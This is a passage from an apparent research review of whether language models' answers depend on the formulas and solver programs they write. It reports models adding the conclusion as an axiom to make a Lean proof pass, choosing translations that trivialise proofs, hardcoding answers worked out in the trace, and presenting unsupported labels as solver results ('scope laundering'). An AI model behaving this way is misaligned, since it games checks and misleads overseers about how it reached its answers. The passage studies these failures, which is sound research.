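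Some of the models may have treated the edited structure as a mistake. To test this, Somov and colleagues told them that someone might have altered the structure and that it took priority over the rest of the prompt. The strongest version of this instruction put the structure above even common sense. They report limited and inconsistent improvements, but on AVeriTeC the strongest version raised F_Strong from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B. Part of the gap for these models apparently arose because they reasonably disregarded a checklist that contradicted the evidence. On CRUXEval the instruction didn't help the largest Qwen model, which went from 16% to 14%.

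Training worked better than instructions. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on pairs of answers to prefer the one that followed the edited structure. For Qwen-3 8B, this raised F_Strong from 52% to 73% on RiceChem and from 30% to 37% on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklist from 72% to 93%, but F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%. A model can therefore become more accurate and more consistent with what it writes without depending on it more.

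### The missing test on first-order formulas

None of these tasks uses first-order logic, and no one appears to have published an experiment that involves editing a model's own first-order formulas and then asking the model for the verdict. Such an experiment would be easy to run, for example by deleting Moth(cerura) from a model's formulas for the moth problem and asking for the verdict again. Strong models can solve FOLIO problems from the text, as they can CRUXEval problems, so they might well bypass their formulas too, but this is a guess.

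In the closest experiment on FOLIO, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026, *Beyond Surface Forms*) edited the problems themselves. They changed an operator in the premises' formulas, for instance by replacing "or" with "and" or deleting a "not", and used a prover to find the new label. A language model then rewrote the English sentence to match, so the new problem was consistent. The models under test answered it with chain of thought.

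The experiment covered seven small and medium-sized models. When an edit left the label unchanged, their accuracy on FOLIO changed by no more than 6 points compared with the original problems. When an edit changed the label, accuracy fell by 5 to 29 points, and the models gave the old label in 16% to 42% of cases. Thatikonda and colleagues suspect that the models partly rely on patterns learned from the original questions and answers. Qwen3-4B is an exception because it lost 23 points but gave the old label least often, so the new problems were probably just harder for it. A test on formulas would need results like these for comparison, because a model that misses a change in the text may miss a change in the formulas for the same reason.

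Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, tested individual reasoning steps on 50 PrOntoQA problems. He replaced a predicate in the English premises with an invented word and checked which steps of GPT-4o's chain of thought changed. The step changed in all 150 cases where the premise supplied the predicate in the step's conclusion. In two thirds of the problems, some step did not change when a premise required for its proof was altered. These were all premises such as "Alex is a wumpus", whose predicate differs from the one in the step's conclusion. Nakamura calls this a blind spot of the test. The experiment shows that the steps depend on the premises, but the answer might still not depend on the steps.

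### Comparing a model's answer with what its formulas entail

Researchers can also compare the model's own label with the label a prover derives from the model's formulas, which requires no editing. *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) did this with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The data consisted of six sets of 300 sentence pairs, each set on a different topic, and two of the sets only distinguished entailment from non-entailment.

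Zephyr either gave a label directly, or wrote a formula for each sentence and then gave a label. Prover9 derived another label from the same formulas. The table gives each label equal weight and counts formulas that Prover9 rejected as wrong answers:

| Topic | Label only | Formulas, then Zephyr's label | Same formulas, Prover9's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | 53% | 61% | 36% |
| Conditionals | 33% | 58% | 69% |
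| Negation | 17% | 50% | 65% |
| Quantifiers | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| Word meaning (two labels) | 51% | 61% | 46% |
| Replacing words with broader or narrower ones (two labels) | 47% | 47% | 44% |

Writing formulas improved Zephyr's own answers on five topics and made almost no difference on the sixth. Noble and colleagues suggest that asking for formulas leads the model to attend to the logical relations between the sentences. They didn't compare this with asking for another kind of text, so any extra writing may also help.

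They conclude that deriving the label from the formulas works worse than letting the model answer. On these averages, Prover9 did better than Zephyr on conditionals and negation, but much of its score came from neutral pairs, where formulas that mistakenly fail to connect also give the right label. On the first four topics, among pairs that required a proof, Prover9 beat Zephyr only on contradictions involving negation.

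The contradictions are the most informative about whether Zephyr's answers depend on its formulas. For comparatives, Zephyr labeled 95% of the contradictions correctly, but Prover9 could not derive any of them from Zephyr's formulas. In a typical example, Russell is taller than Felix and as tall as Clifton, but Felix is taller than Clifton. To detect the contradiction, a prover needs formulas for how "taller" and "as tall as" behave. Readers know this without being told, and Zephyr evidently also used something beyond its formulas. For negation, Prover9 found 98% of the contradictions and Zephyr only 60%. So in at least 38% of these pairs, Zephyr wrote formulas that were enough to prove the contradiction but then gave a different answer.

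In another condition, Zephyr also wrote formulas for relevant general knowledge. Prover9 then labeled every pair of comparatives an entailment, regardless of the correct label. Contradictions among the formulas would explain this, as would added knowledge that implied far too much.

### Contracts judged by a model and by Z3

*Know Your Limits* describes the same kind of comparison with larger models and real confidentiality agreements. A model translates a contract clause and a statement about it into first-order logic. Z3 then decides whether the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The model also labels the same formulas itself, with instructions to give the label that Z3 would produce.

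The labels in the dataset, ContractNLI, reflected how people interpret contracts. The researchers relabeled part of it for strict entailment, which changed 109 labels, 89 of them to Neutral. The text reports 400 relabeled examples, but the label counts add up to 500. Modified versions of some examples brought the total to 610. The paper's baseline of 48% for always answering Neutral matches 295 Neutral examples out of 610, so 500 is probably correct.

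The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and for unusable programs:

| Model | Judging the English | Judging its own formulas | Z3 | Z3, usable programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 57% |
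| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 59% |

Every model scored higher than Z3. For the four models other than Claude, however, much of the difference comes from programs that Z3 couldn't use even after three rounds of repair. Without those programs, GPT-OSS-120B is only one point ahead of Z3, and Llama is level with it. (Llama's figures are unreliable, because the paper also gives an error rate that would put Z3 at 36.8%.)

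Another reason to doubt Claude's lead of 8.5 points is that the paper's breakdown of Z3's wrong labels by type adds up to only 12% for Claude's formulas. That would mean an accuracy of 88%, higher than Claude's own 83%. The table instead gives 74.5%, which is an error rate of 25.5%. The paper also reports 25.5% as the share of Claude's programs with coding errors, so the authors may have confused the two quantities.

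*Know Your Limits* describes three types of failure:

- In "scope laundering", the model reports an entailment or a contradiction as if it had run the solver, but Z3 finds neither when it runs the formulas. The rate was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 15.3%, and highest for Qwen, at 52.5%, or 28.6% without invalid programs.
- In "implicit constraint blindness", Z3 correctly finds an entailment or contradiction that the model misses, although the formulas contain everything needed. This happened in 0.7% to 4.4% of cases.
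- In program synthesis failures, the model writes faulty Z3 code, for example by mixing up types or misusing quantifiers.

In scope laundering, the model answers a question that the formulas don't settle. This is direct evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the formulas alone.

### Error or sensible assumption?

Such an answer isn't necessarily wrong. In one example, a clause allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the statement to be judged is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The strict label is Neutral because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure, though a lawyer would probably assume that it does. In another example, a clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". The annotators decided that this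 does not entail the statement that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information. The entailment needs only the bridging premise that speaking is a way of disclosing something, which is hardly more controversial than the premise that Harry is a person.

Even the annotators, who had training in formal reasoning, agreed on only 81% of the labels, and they disagreed mainly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral. The pipeline adds to the confusion because the translation prompt told the models to write down the assumptions that a legal context requires, while the annotators were supposed to make no legal assumptions.

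Bridging premises of this kind can't explain why the models beat Z3 on the strict labels, since those labels count the resulting answers as mistakes. According to the paper's breakdown, four of the five models mislabeled Neutral examples as Entailment more often than Z3 did. Some of the models' lead must come from entailments that hold even on the strict reading but were lost in the formulas. Llama, for example, was right not to depend on its formulas in such cases. Z3 labeled 27.3% of the examples Neutral when the correct label was Entailment, compared with 6.7% for Llama itself.

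The extra accuracy therefore seems to come partly from repairing bad translations, and some of the supposed errors are sensible readings. But the model presents both as the result of a formal deduction, so a reader who looks for the reason in the formulas won't find it. If the model wrote the bridging premise as a formula, Z3 could use it and a lawyer could reject it. For cases that the solver labels Neutral, *Know Your Limits* similarly proposes showing lawyers the smallest set of assumptions that would change the result and letting them decide.

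### Checking reasoning after the fact

Some systems use formulas to check an argument that a model has already written. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) has a language model turn the argument into a program for Z3. The program keeps the argument's claims separate from definitions and common knowledge that the model adds. Z3 first checks whether the premises contradict each other, and then whether they entail the conclusion or its negation. The system also rejects a program if the conclusion is among the added definitions or common knowledge. That never happened in the experiments, though the check wouldn't catch an added rule that leads to the conclusion in one step.

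They tested this on 240 chains of thought that people had labeled as logically correct or not, half from each of two question-answering datasets. For comparison, the same models judged the reasoning directly:

| Dataset | Model | Direct judgment | FoVer | FoVer, programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-4o | 55.0% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| MuSiQue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 78.3% | 84.7% |
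| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 59.2% | 82.6% |
| StrategyQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8% | 68.3% | 82.8% |

FoVer did better on MuSiQue, which asks about specific facts, than on StrategyQA, which has vaguer wording and where more programs failed to run. Letting the model add common knowledge helped in all four cases, by 15 points for Claude on StrategyQA. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a related checker for longer reasoning. It represents the reasoning as a series of states, starting from facts such as Betty having $50, and separates these facts from goals, which only the last state has to meet.

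Checkers like these are subject to the problems of translation. For example, the silent corrections that Cornish and colleagues found can lead a checker to approve a step that the model never wrote.

Even with a perfect translation, a checker tests whether the stated steps are valid, not whether they produced the answer. It would accept a valid proof that a model wrote after reaching its answer by some shortcut. It would also reject GPT-4's reversed rule about Mike's visa, even though that mistake may well have led GPT-4 to its answer.

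## Studies of how models arrive at their formulas

A prover's verdict depends on the formulas, but a model may have chosen the formulas to suit an answer it had already worked out. Two studies from 2026 looked for this. Amonkar and colleagues examined the reasoning traces that models produce before writing a program, to see how much of the problem the models solve in them. Kim and colleagues checked the formulas for changes that made a proof possible.

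### Solving in the reasoning trace

Amonkar and colleagues used constraint problems, in which the task is to find values for some unknowns that satisfy a list of conditions. The model should only write a program, which produces the values when run. They defined solver-like behavior as text in the trace that assigns, tests or rules out values of the unknowns. Restating the conditions or planning the program doesn't count.

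In their example puzzle, Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, Ann sits to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. If Ann and Bob don't have to be neighbors, two seatings work: Ann, Bob, Cy and Ann, Cy, Bob. If the model only plans a variable for each person's chair, its trace contains no solving. If it works out that Ann must have chair 1 because neither Bob nor Cy can, the trace is solver-like and reaches a partial answer. If it then puts Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3, the trace reaches a complete answer.

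The program that follows gets one of four labels:

| Label | What the program does | In the seating puzzle, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | prints an answer it doesn't compute | prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" |
| Partly fixed | computes the answer, but with some decisions copied from the trace | puts Ann in chair 1 and searches for the other two |
| Steered | searches all possibilities, but in a way that favors the trace's answer | tries Bob in chair 2 first because the trace put him there |
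| Independent | searches under all the conditions | tries all six seatings until one fits |

All programs except the independent ones take something from the trace. If the trace reached a complete answer, two more labels record whether the program's output matches that answer and whether the answer is correct.

The experiment used 100 problems from each of four datasets: finding a time for a meeting, planning a day of visits to friends around a city, zebra puzzles, and BlocksWorld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. Models wrote programs in Python, where they had to program the search themselves, and in a language where they only had to state the problem (Z3 for three datasets and the planning language PDDL for BlocksWorld). The Python and Z3 prompts included an instruction to let the program do the solving. The models produced 2,000 outputs in total. DeepSeek used only one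 language per dataset because the model behind its interface changed during the study.

A script cannot detect solving in prose, so another language model, Gemma 4 31B, labeled each paragraph of the traces. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per problem | Tokens spent on solving | Complete answers in the trace that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
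| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26,572 | 6,123 | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15,310 | 3,788 | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,892 | 575 | 13% |

Overall, 85% of the traces contained solving, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, the solver-like paragraphs alone contained a complete answer. On the problems about visiting friends, solving rose from an average of 3,873 tokens for the smallest third of the problems to 10,971 for the largest third, where a solver is most useful.

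Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had already observed this behavior on a smaller scale. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, they sorted 160 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 by hand. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about the code. They suggest this is probably because companies train reasoning models to reach solutions, and the models keep trying to do so even when the task is only to formalize.

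### What the programs did with the answer

Most programs ignored the answer in the trace and computed it again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took something from the trace: 47 were hardcoded, 88 partly fixed and 28 steered. Forty of the hardcoded programs were Python programs that GPT-OSS wrote for the problems about visiting friends. One of them only prints an itinerary in which the visitor waits at Nob Hill until 10:58, travels for 17 minutes and meets Robert at 11:15.

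Inheritance matters most when the answer in the trace is wrong:

| Program | Cases with a wrong answer in the trace | Programs with correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 19 | 0 |
| Partly fixed | 13 | 1 |
| Steered | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 84 | 27 (32%) |

Independent programs can correct a mistake in the trace, but 37 of the 84 printed the same wrong answer. A model that misreads a condition will probably make the same mistake in its trace and its program, and the program's search can't fix that. Amonkar and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge may have missed subtler kinds of inheritance. The check on these program labels was weaker than the one on paragraphs. A human agreed with 38 of 40 labels, but had seen the judge's evidence first.

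When the answer in the trace was right, at least 93% of the programs of each kind were correct, including all 26 hardcoded ones. Someone who checks only the output therefore can't tell a program that searches for the answer from one that prints a finished answer.

One of the traces printed in the paper suggests that the model's answer helped determine how it interpreted a condition, an influence the study's labels don't cover. GPT-OSS had to find half an hour on Monday for Emily, Melissa and Frank, and Frank did not want to meet after 9:30. The model first left open whether the meeting had to end by 9:30 or only start by then, and found that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only free slot. Later, while planning the code, it referred back to this unique solution and chose to require an end by 9:30 "to be safe". The study still counts the program as independent, because it treats interpreting a condition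 as part of formalizing. The choice didn't change the result here, since Melissa is busy from 9:30 and both readings give the same slot.

The share of the trace spent on solving also depended on the language. On the problems about visiting friends, solving took up 38% of the average trace with Python and 18% with Z3, because in Python the model has to program a search over the order of visits, while Z3 finds the order itself. The difference was only 6 points for meeting times and 3 for zebra puzzles, where the search is easier to program. For BlocksWorld it was 16 points, but the PDDL prompt also supplied a file with the start and goal positions, which may explain part of the difference. First-order logic, like Z3, only states the problem, so the Z3 figures are the closest available to what one might see with LINC.

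### Warnings, batches and placeholders

Amonkar and colleagues tried to discourage the behavior in three ways. One was to add either of two warnings to the prompt. One warning described the outcome to avoid, a program that merely prints an answer from the trace, and the other described the act of calculating with the given values. The latter gave the example of a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The trace should explain how to convert the hourly rate, but not work out that she earned $10.

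They also tried putting five problems into one prompt and asking for five programs. The model could then design the code once but would still have to solve each problem separately.

Finally, they replaced the values in a problem with placeholders. A calendar problem might then list Person2's meetings on Day1 as T3 to T2 and T4 to T6. The placeholder numbers are shuffled, so T3 can be earlier than T2. The program receives the actual names and times only when it runs, so the model can describe the problem's structure but has no times to compare.

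| Change | Tokens spent on solving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the outcome | −23% | +1 point |
| Warning about the act | −15% | no change |
| Five problems per prompt | −62% | −5.9 points |
| Placeholders | −97% | +2.6 points |

(Each change is relative to the original prompt on the same problems. The sets of problems differ between rows. On the problems used for the placeholders, the warnings reduced solving by 32% and 18%.)

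The warnings reduced the share of the trace devoted to solving by about a quarter. GPT-OSS's hardcoded itineraries fell from 40 to 0 with one warning and to 1 with the other. But its partly hardcoded programs for the same problems rose from 11 to 15 with the warning about the outcome and fell to 7 with the other. Some programs no longer printed a hardcoded itinerary but still used an order of visits taken from the trace.

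Batching shortened the solving and the whole trace by about the same proportion, so the share of the trace spent on solving hardly changed. Accuracy on zebra puzzles fell by 15 to 26 points.

Placeholders were far more effective. The share of traces with any solving fell from 94% to 15%, and the true share is probably even lower, since the judge overcounted in these traces. GPT-OSS's accuracy on the Python problems about visiting friends rose from 66% to 82%, partly because it could no longer copy wrong itineraries, though the gain could be due to chance. However, Qwen's reasoning grew by 54% per problem. In the longest traces the researchers read, the extra text was about making sure the program could handle values it might receive, such as a meeting that ends at 24:00.

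Placeholders also prevent a model from working out the answer without writing the steps down, because its input doesn't contain the values. A model that is only warned might still do this, and it wouldn't show up in the token counts.

The method needs problems whose values can be cleanly separated from their structure, and the researchers applied it only to planning meeting times and visits to friends. FOLIO problems have no such values. Replacing "Mia" with "Person1" would not hide the answer, because whether she passed follows from the words "student", "took logic" and "passed", which the translator needs to see.

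### Formulas that make a proof possible

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on entailment problems like LINC's, with 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a dataset of multi-step arguments with yes-or-no questions. Each model wrote both the formulas and the proof in Lean 4, which checks the proof but not the translation. If Lean rejected the code, the model received the error message and could revise its work, with up to three attempts. LINC's models don't receive Prover9's output, so they can't revise their formulas in response to it.

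The study defines formalization gaming as a mistake in the formulas that makes a proof possible where faithful formulas would not. This definition concerns the effect, not what the model intended. Kim and colleagues sort the possible mistakes into four categories:

| Category | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | wrong connective, negation, quantifier, scope, predicate or name; reversed implication; swapped arguments |
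| Fabrication | a premise that the text doesn't state, or the conclusion itself as a premise |
| Omission | a missing premise, or a missing condition within one |
| Contradiction | premises that can't all be true together |

The types of mistranslation come from earlier research, including a study of 604,000 wrong translations by students. That research looked at one sentence at a time, so Kim and colleagues added the other categories to cover whole problems. Some mistakes, such as a missing premise, are not gaming, since they usually prevent a proof.

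In the one-pass design, the model wrote the formulas and the proof together, under three conditions. In the baseline, it chose the label itself. In the directed condition, it had to prove that the conclusion is True or report failure, and in a separate run it had to do the same for False. The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the example of a model reporting failure. In the two-stage design, the model first wrote only the formulas. It then received them back with the English text and had to write the proof without changing the formulas.

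These are the FOLIO results for the baseline and the two-stage design, averaged over three runs and counting only code that Lean accepted:

| Model | Design | Accuracy | Share answered Uncertain | True and False answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | one pass | 85.3% | 43.1% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one pass | 86.6% | 42.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | two stages | 69.9% | 26.9% | 70.5% |
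| DeepSeek-R1 | two stages | 76.4% | 36.7% | 78.2% |

In one pass, both models were cautious, answering Uncertain on more than 34% of problems, the share that have this label. When prompted to prove something that didn't follow, they mostly reported failure.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the formulas behind 124 wrong True or False answers from the one-pass design and found them faithful in 95 cases. A valid proof from faithful formulas can't give a wrong verdict, so in these cases the dataset's label must be wrong, the text must be ambiguous or contradictory, or the judge must have missed a mistake. Contradictory stories like those about James and Hannah account for some of these cases. After Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty FOLIO problems, each condition had at most four left for which a model had proved both True and False.

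They conclude that there was no systematic gaming in one pass. The data fit this conclusion, but the 29 unfaithful cases were unevenly distributed, with four in the baseline, eight in the directed condition and 17 in the nudged one. The directed and nudged conditions had the same number of attempts, so the hint, or the missing example of failure, may have doubled the number of unfaithful formalizations. The numbers are small, so this comparison is only suggestive. The most common mistake, with 11 cases, was adding general knowledge as a premise.

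The search also concentrated on wrong answers and on problems with proofs in both directions. Kim and colleagues checked only a sample of the correct answers, and they acknowledge that unfaithful formulas may have produced some of the rest.

### Fabricated axioms in the two-stage design

Separating translation from proof was meant to keep the model from adjusting the formulas. But the model was only told not to change them, and a program compared the formulas from the two stages afterward. In 909 attempts (three runs of all 303 problems), GPT-5 added axioms in 107 cases, 73 of them on FOLIO. DeepSeek-R1 added one axiom and modified another.

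The judge classified 105 of GPT-5's fabrications, leaving out two from faulty problems:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A contradiction | 12 |
| Other, or faithful after all | 4 |

In the 59 cases where GPT-5 added the conclusion as a premise, the proof consists of citing that premise. The 17 additions of general knowledge are easier to defend because some deductions in FOLIO need an extra premise to connect the given ones to the conclusion.

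GPT-5 seems to have fabricated axioms mainly when it got stuck. It did so on 88 problems, 73 of which also had runs without a fabricated axiom. On those 73, it needed 2.06 attempts on average in the runs with a fabricated axiom and 1.31 in the others.

The prompt may have encouraged the model to add the conclusion as an axiom. It called for complete code with a valid proof, and its only example had one. But 131 of the 203 FOLIO conclusions are labeled False or Uncertain, so a faithful translation of these conclusions should have no proof. The model could still answer Uncertain, but the instructions called for a proof even then, and adding the conclusion as an axiom is one way to supply it. Kim and colleagues mention the related problem that the model couldn't go back to the translation after finding a gap.

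Models also fabricate axioms when no proof has failed. They did so with the contracts in *Know Your Limits*, where the prompt had asked for legal assumptions.

DeepSeek-R1 kept its formulas fixed but was much less accurate in two stages than in one. On FOLIO problems labeled Uncertain, it answered True or False 55 times over three runs, compared with 12 in the baseline. Its mistakes were in the translation, so comparing the two stages can't reveal them.

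### The Olympic medals

Case 177, from FOLIO, shows both patterns. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, and the correct label is True.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | WonMostMedalsInLocation(US, Tokyo) | wonMostMedals(US, lastOlympic) |
| Conclusion | WonMostMedalsInEvent(US, LastOlympics) | wonMostMedals(US, lastOlympic) |
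| In the second stage | adds the conclusion as an axiom | proves the conclusion from the identical premise |
| Answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5's translation follows the wording, in which the premise names a place and the conclusion names an event. The proof therefore needs a rule that if an event took place somewhere and a country won the most medals there, that country won the most medals at the event. GPT-5 instead added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered Uncertain, and its response described the axiom as not legitimate.

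DeepSeek-R1's trace shows that the same ambiguity came up during translation. It includes the remark that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and the model used that reading. The premise and the conclusion became the same formula, so the proof was trivial.

Accuracy scoring counts DeepSeek-R1 as right and GPT-5 as wrong, but GPT-5's formula is the better translation of the premise. DeepSeek-R1's formula matches how most people would read the premise, but it puts an inference into the translation, where nobody checking the proof would see it. The missing rule is also not entirely safe, because Tokyo hosted the summer games in 1964 too, so "in Tokyo" doesn't strictly settle which games are meant.

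DeepSeek-R1's trace shows that it considered the effect on the proof before choosing a formula, but GPT-5's full reasoning isn't public, so its reasons for adding the axiom are unknown.

### What the judge and the trace can miss

The judge missed DeepSeek-R1's substitution in Case 177 and another in Case 41, which comes from the one-pass baseline. The conclusion in Case 41 mentions "a design by Max", meaning one he created, but DeepSeek-R1 used the predicate Adores, as if Max liked the design. This reinterpretation is explicit in the trace. The trace then ends with Uncertain, but the final answer was True and the correct label was False. The complete trace, which the judge did not receive, therefore shows the mistranslation but not why the model answered True.

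Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six missed errors and some false alarms, where the judge had rejected a correct formula because it was phrased differently. The 50 came from cases that had already looked suspicious for some other reason, so they can't be used to estimate how often the judge would miss a mistake behind an ordinary correct answer.

Neither study covers the strongest current models. Newer ones have replaced GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and the closed models that Amonkar and colleagues considered return at most a summary of their reasoning, which is not enough to measure solver-like behavior. Even a complete trace may omit some of the model's computation. On CRUXEval, the larger Qwen models apparently computed answers from the code without using the written values. A trace that shows no solving is therefore only weak evidence that the model hadn't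 computed an answer.

### Is solving in the trace a fault?

The clearest objection to a model solving the problem itself is that a solver could do the same work more reliably and with less computation. A more serious objection is that solving the problem might make the model write worse programs. Amonkar and colleagues (2025) found that models did better answering directly than writing programs in 16 of 24 combinations of model and dataset (15 according to the abstract), and they suggest that solver-like reasoning was part of the reason. Vossel and colleagues also observed that step-by-step reasoning sometimes makes a model overwrite a correct first-order translation.

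The larger 2026 study doesn't support the idea that more solving lowers accuracy. When Amonkar and colleagues compared different outputs for the same problem, ten more percentage points of solving was associated with a 0.7-point change in accuracy, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Programs that followed a trace with no solving were correct less often, by nine points. Most of that gap came from crashes, which affected 25% of these programs and 12% of the others. Working through the problem may help a model write code that runs, but the models evidently didn't need to do it, since accuracy didn't fall when placeholders removed nearly all the solving.

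The duplicated work could help catch errors. In 1,174 cases, an independent program ran and the trace contained a complete answer to compare with the program's. The two agreed in 1,027 cases, and only about 37 of those shared answers were wrong. Checking for disagreements would take little extra effort, although it would miss a misreading that affects both answers.

Solving does harm when the answer changes the formulas. This seems uncommon in constraint puzzles, because the conditions are explicit and most programs encode them all. Ordinary English leaves a translator more freedom to choose predicates and interpret vague sentences, so the answer can influence the formulas in more ways, as it did with the medals. We don't know how often this happens on FOLIO, because Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much solving the traces contained, and Amonkar and colleagues didn't test entailment.

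One could measure how much the conclusion influences the translation of the premises by leaving it out of some prompts. A model would translate a story's premises several times with the conclusion and several times without it, using the same list of predicates each time, and Z3 would test which translations are equivalent. If translations made with and without the conclusion differed more often than translations made under the same condition, the conclusion would be affecting the translation.
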